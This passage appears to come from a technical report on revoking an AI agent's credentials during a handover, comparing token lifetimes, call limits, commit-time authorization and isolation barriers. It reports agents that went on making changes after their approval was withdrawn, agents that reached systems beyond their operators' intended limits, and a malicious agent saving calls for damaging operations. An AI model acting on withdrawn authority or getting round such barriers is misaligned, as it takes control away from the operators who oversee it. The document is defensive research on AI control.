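| Method | Calls possible after withdrawal | Waiting added to an hour's work | If the issuer is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | Up to 18,000 | 0.02 seconds | A can work for up to an hour |
| One-minute token | Up to 300 | 1.2 seconds | A stops within a minute |
| Check at every call | Only those already accepted | 6 minutes | A stops at once |

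The last column applies to every healthy agent that uses the same issuer. With a check at every call, a brief failure of the issuer stops all of them, much as EC2 couldn't start new virtual machines when its lease checks failed in October 2025. One-minute tokens would let them work through a failure of a few seconds. A check at every call seems worth six minutes an hour for the customer table, but excessive for an agent that only reads public web pages.

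Revoking one token may also leave others working. A may have used it to create a second token or start a job that no longer needs the token. Many databases check a login only when a connection opens, so an administrator has to close A's open connections as well as disable its login. If A and B share a login, disabling it stops both, which is a good reason to give each agent its own.

An agent that holds fewer permissions leaves less to withdraw. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) built a monitor called Portico that gives a coding agent access to a resource for one part of its task and removes the access when that part ends. Portico refused all ten attempts to reuse the access afterwards, while a comparison system that made the same grants but never withdrew them allowed all ten. Because Portico removes access only when the work has ended, somebody still has to decide that the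 work is over if the agent goes silent halfway through.

### Limiting the number of calls

A token's lifetime is a poor limit on a fast agent, because the faster it runs, the more calls it can make after its credentials are withdrawn. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) suggests limiting the number of calls instead. The paper compares a credential to a processor's cached copy of data. When the original data changes, the computer must stop its processors from using old copies, a requirement hardware designers call coherence. In Parakhin's "capability coherence", agents' credentials are the copies, and a revocation is the change that has to reach them.

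Each credential allows n operations, after which the agent has to ask the issuer for another, and the issuer refuses if it has withdrawn the agent's authority. An agent that has used k of its n operations when its authority is withdrawn can perform at most n − k more, however fast it works. If the agent instead has a token that lasts T seconds and makes v calls a second, it can make up to v × T calls.

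Parakhin, who works at the identity-software company Okta, compared four methods in a simulation. In the first scenario, one sales agent makes 100 calls in each tick, the simulation's unit of time. In the second, ten payment agents act in about half of the ticks. In the third, five agents suddenly speed up, and a monitoring system withdraws their credentials automatically. The table gives the average number of unauthorised calls over ten runs:

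| Method | Fast sales agent | Payment agents | Agents that suddenly speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify agents of the withdrawal at once | 500 | 14.9 | 108 |
| Wait for the token to expire | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Have agents check at intervals | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Limit the number of calls | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The first column follows from the formulas, because the sales agent never changes speed. The results also depend on the token lifetimes Parakhin chose. The payment agents' tokens had only 20 ticks left at the withdrawal, and expiry did slightly better than the limit on calls. In the last scenario, the tokens lasted 3,000 ticks but the simulation ended after 300, so none could expire. The results support a limit on calls for fast agents, but don't show that it is better in general.

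With a limit of 50 calls per credential, 2% of calls need a new credential, and with a limit of 10, 10% do. Something other than the agent has to keep the count, because a faulty agent could ignore the limit. If several services accept the same credential, they have to share one count.

The limit has a serious weakness in a handover because B can't make itself safe by waiting. If A has 40 calls left and goes silent for a week, it can still make all 40 when it resumes. If the credential instead expired after 50 calls or five minutes, whichever came first, B would know how long to wait. Even so, a single call could delete the customer table, and Parakhin acknowledges that a malicious agent could save its remaining calls for the most damaging operations. In their work on shared budgets, Zhu and Wang describe his limit as complementary to an epoch, which lets the resource refuse the old holder's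 next call.

### Checking authority as the change happens

A check at every call still leaves a gap if somebody withdraws the approval between the check and the change. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization to close it. The resource checks the agent's authority in the same indivisible step in which it makes the change permanent. Applied to A's change to the customer table, it would require that:

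- A's approval is still valid.
- The facts behind the approval, such as the table's current version, haven't changed.
- Any work that had to come first, such as a backup, is complete.
- The request matches the approved change exactly.
- Nobody has cancelled or replaced A's attempt.

A single approval has to meet all of these conditions. Suppose approval 3 was for version 7 of the table. The table moves to version 8, and somebody gives approval 4 for that version and then withdraws it. If a system checks separately whether any approval is valid and whether any approval covers version 8, approval 3 passes the first check and approval 4 passes the second, although no valid approval covers version 8.

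Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice a withdrawal by themselves. Five models each worked through 18 tasks with instructions to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. During each task, the approval or one of the conditions changed. The table shows how often the agents completed the task anyway when the service didn't check their authority:

| Model | No signal | Received a notice | Could look up the status |
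|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider refused some requests. A notice worked well for the three strongest models, but most models didn't make good use of the status tool. Only GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always looked up the status after the change. A notice can also arrive too late. Qwen often sent its change together with the preparatory step, before any notice could reach it.

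In a coding test, these three models fixed bugs and tried to publish the results after the owner had silently withdrawn approval for the live site. A service that checked only the state of the code published all 12 versions. With commit-time authorization, the service published none, and in 11 of the 12 runs the agent then published to a separately approved test site, as its instructions allowed. This is useful for handovers because it suggests that an agent that resumes and is refused may find permitted work instead of just retrying.

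The method is harder to use when the approval and the resource belong to different services, because the approval check and the write can't happen in a single step. The approval service then issues a reservation for one exact change, which the resource accepts only once and for a short time. In a test where the withdrawal came after the agent's last check, all 15 changes went through without reservations, and none did with reservations. However, if the withdrawal comes after the approval service has issued a reservation, the change can still go through until the reservation expires.

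The reservation procedure took about 50 milliseconds per change, a quarter of the time available to an agent making 5 changes a second. Short reservations also waste work. When 16 workers shared one client program, almost none of their changes finished within 100 milliseconds. When each worker had its own program, about 96% did, as long as the workers changed different things.

Santos-Grueiro proved the method's rules with a proof-checking program. The proofs assume that the policy lists every fact that matters and that every change passes through the check.

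### When A counts as isolated

Zhu and Wang combine the withdrawal of authority with a search for what the agent left behind:

1. The organisation retires A's grant in a central record. Nobody can now issue or extend authority under it.
2. Each resource puts up a barrier that refuses any later request relying on that grant.
3. Each service then lists what it still holds from A, including tasks, messages and credentials, and gives a receipt for every change that it accepted before the barrier.
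4. A coordinator matches the messages between services and combines the lists.

The database rejects requests that a forgotten script sends after the barriers are in place, so the script does no harm. B can see from the receipts what A changed before the barriers were in place.

The verdict can be that A's authority is finished, that something from A is still active, or that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. If an outside service can neither refuse A's requests nor report on them, the verdict is always the third, and waiting doesn't change that. B could still take over the resources whose barriers are up and leave the others until somebody has checked them.

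Zhu and Wang tested what happens when a cancellation reaches a worker that has already scheduled a change. With the cancellation alone, the resource accepted the late change in both runs. It also accepted the change when the grant had been retired in the central record but the resource had no barrier. When the grant had been retired and the barrier was in place, the resource refused the change, even after a restart and when a second process was working from old records. These were among 17 small tests on one machine, none involving a real outside service. They show that adding the barrier stopped the late change, but not how many real services could provide one.

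The barrier can identify a request as A's only if it carries A's grant, so, like a fencing token, it doesn't cover other logins or routes. In several tests in 2026, AI agents reached systems beyond their operators' intended limits, so an organisation can't assume that every request passes through its checks. Before declaring A isolated, it should compare its list of routes with the resource's logs. If the logs show a connection that isn't on the list, B should wait until somebody has traced and closed it.
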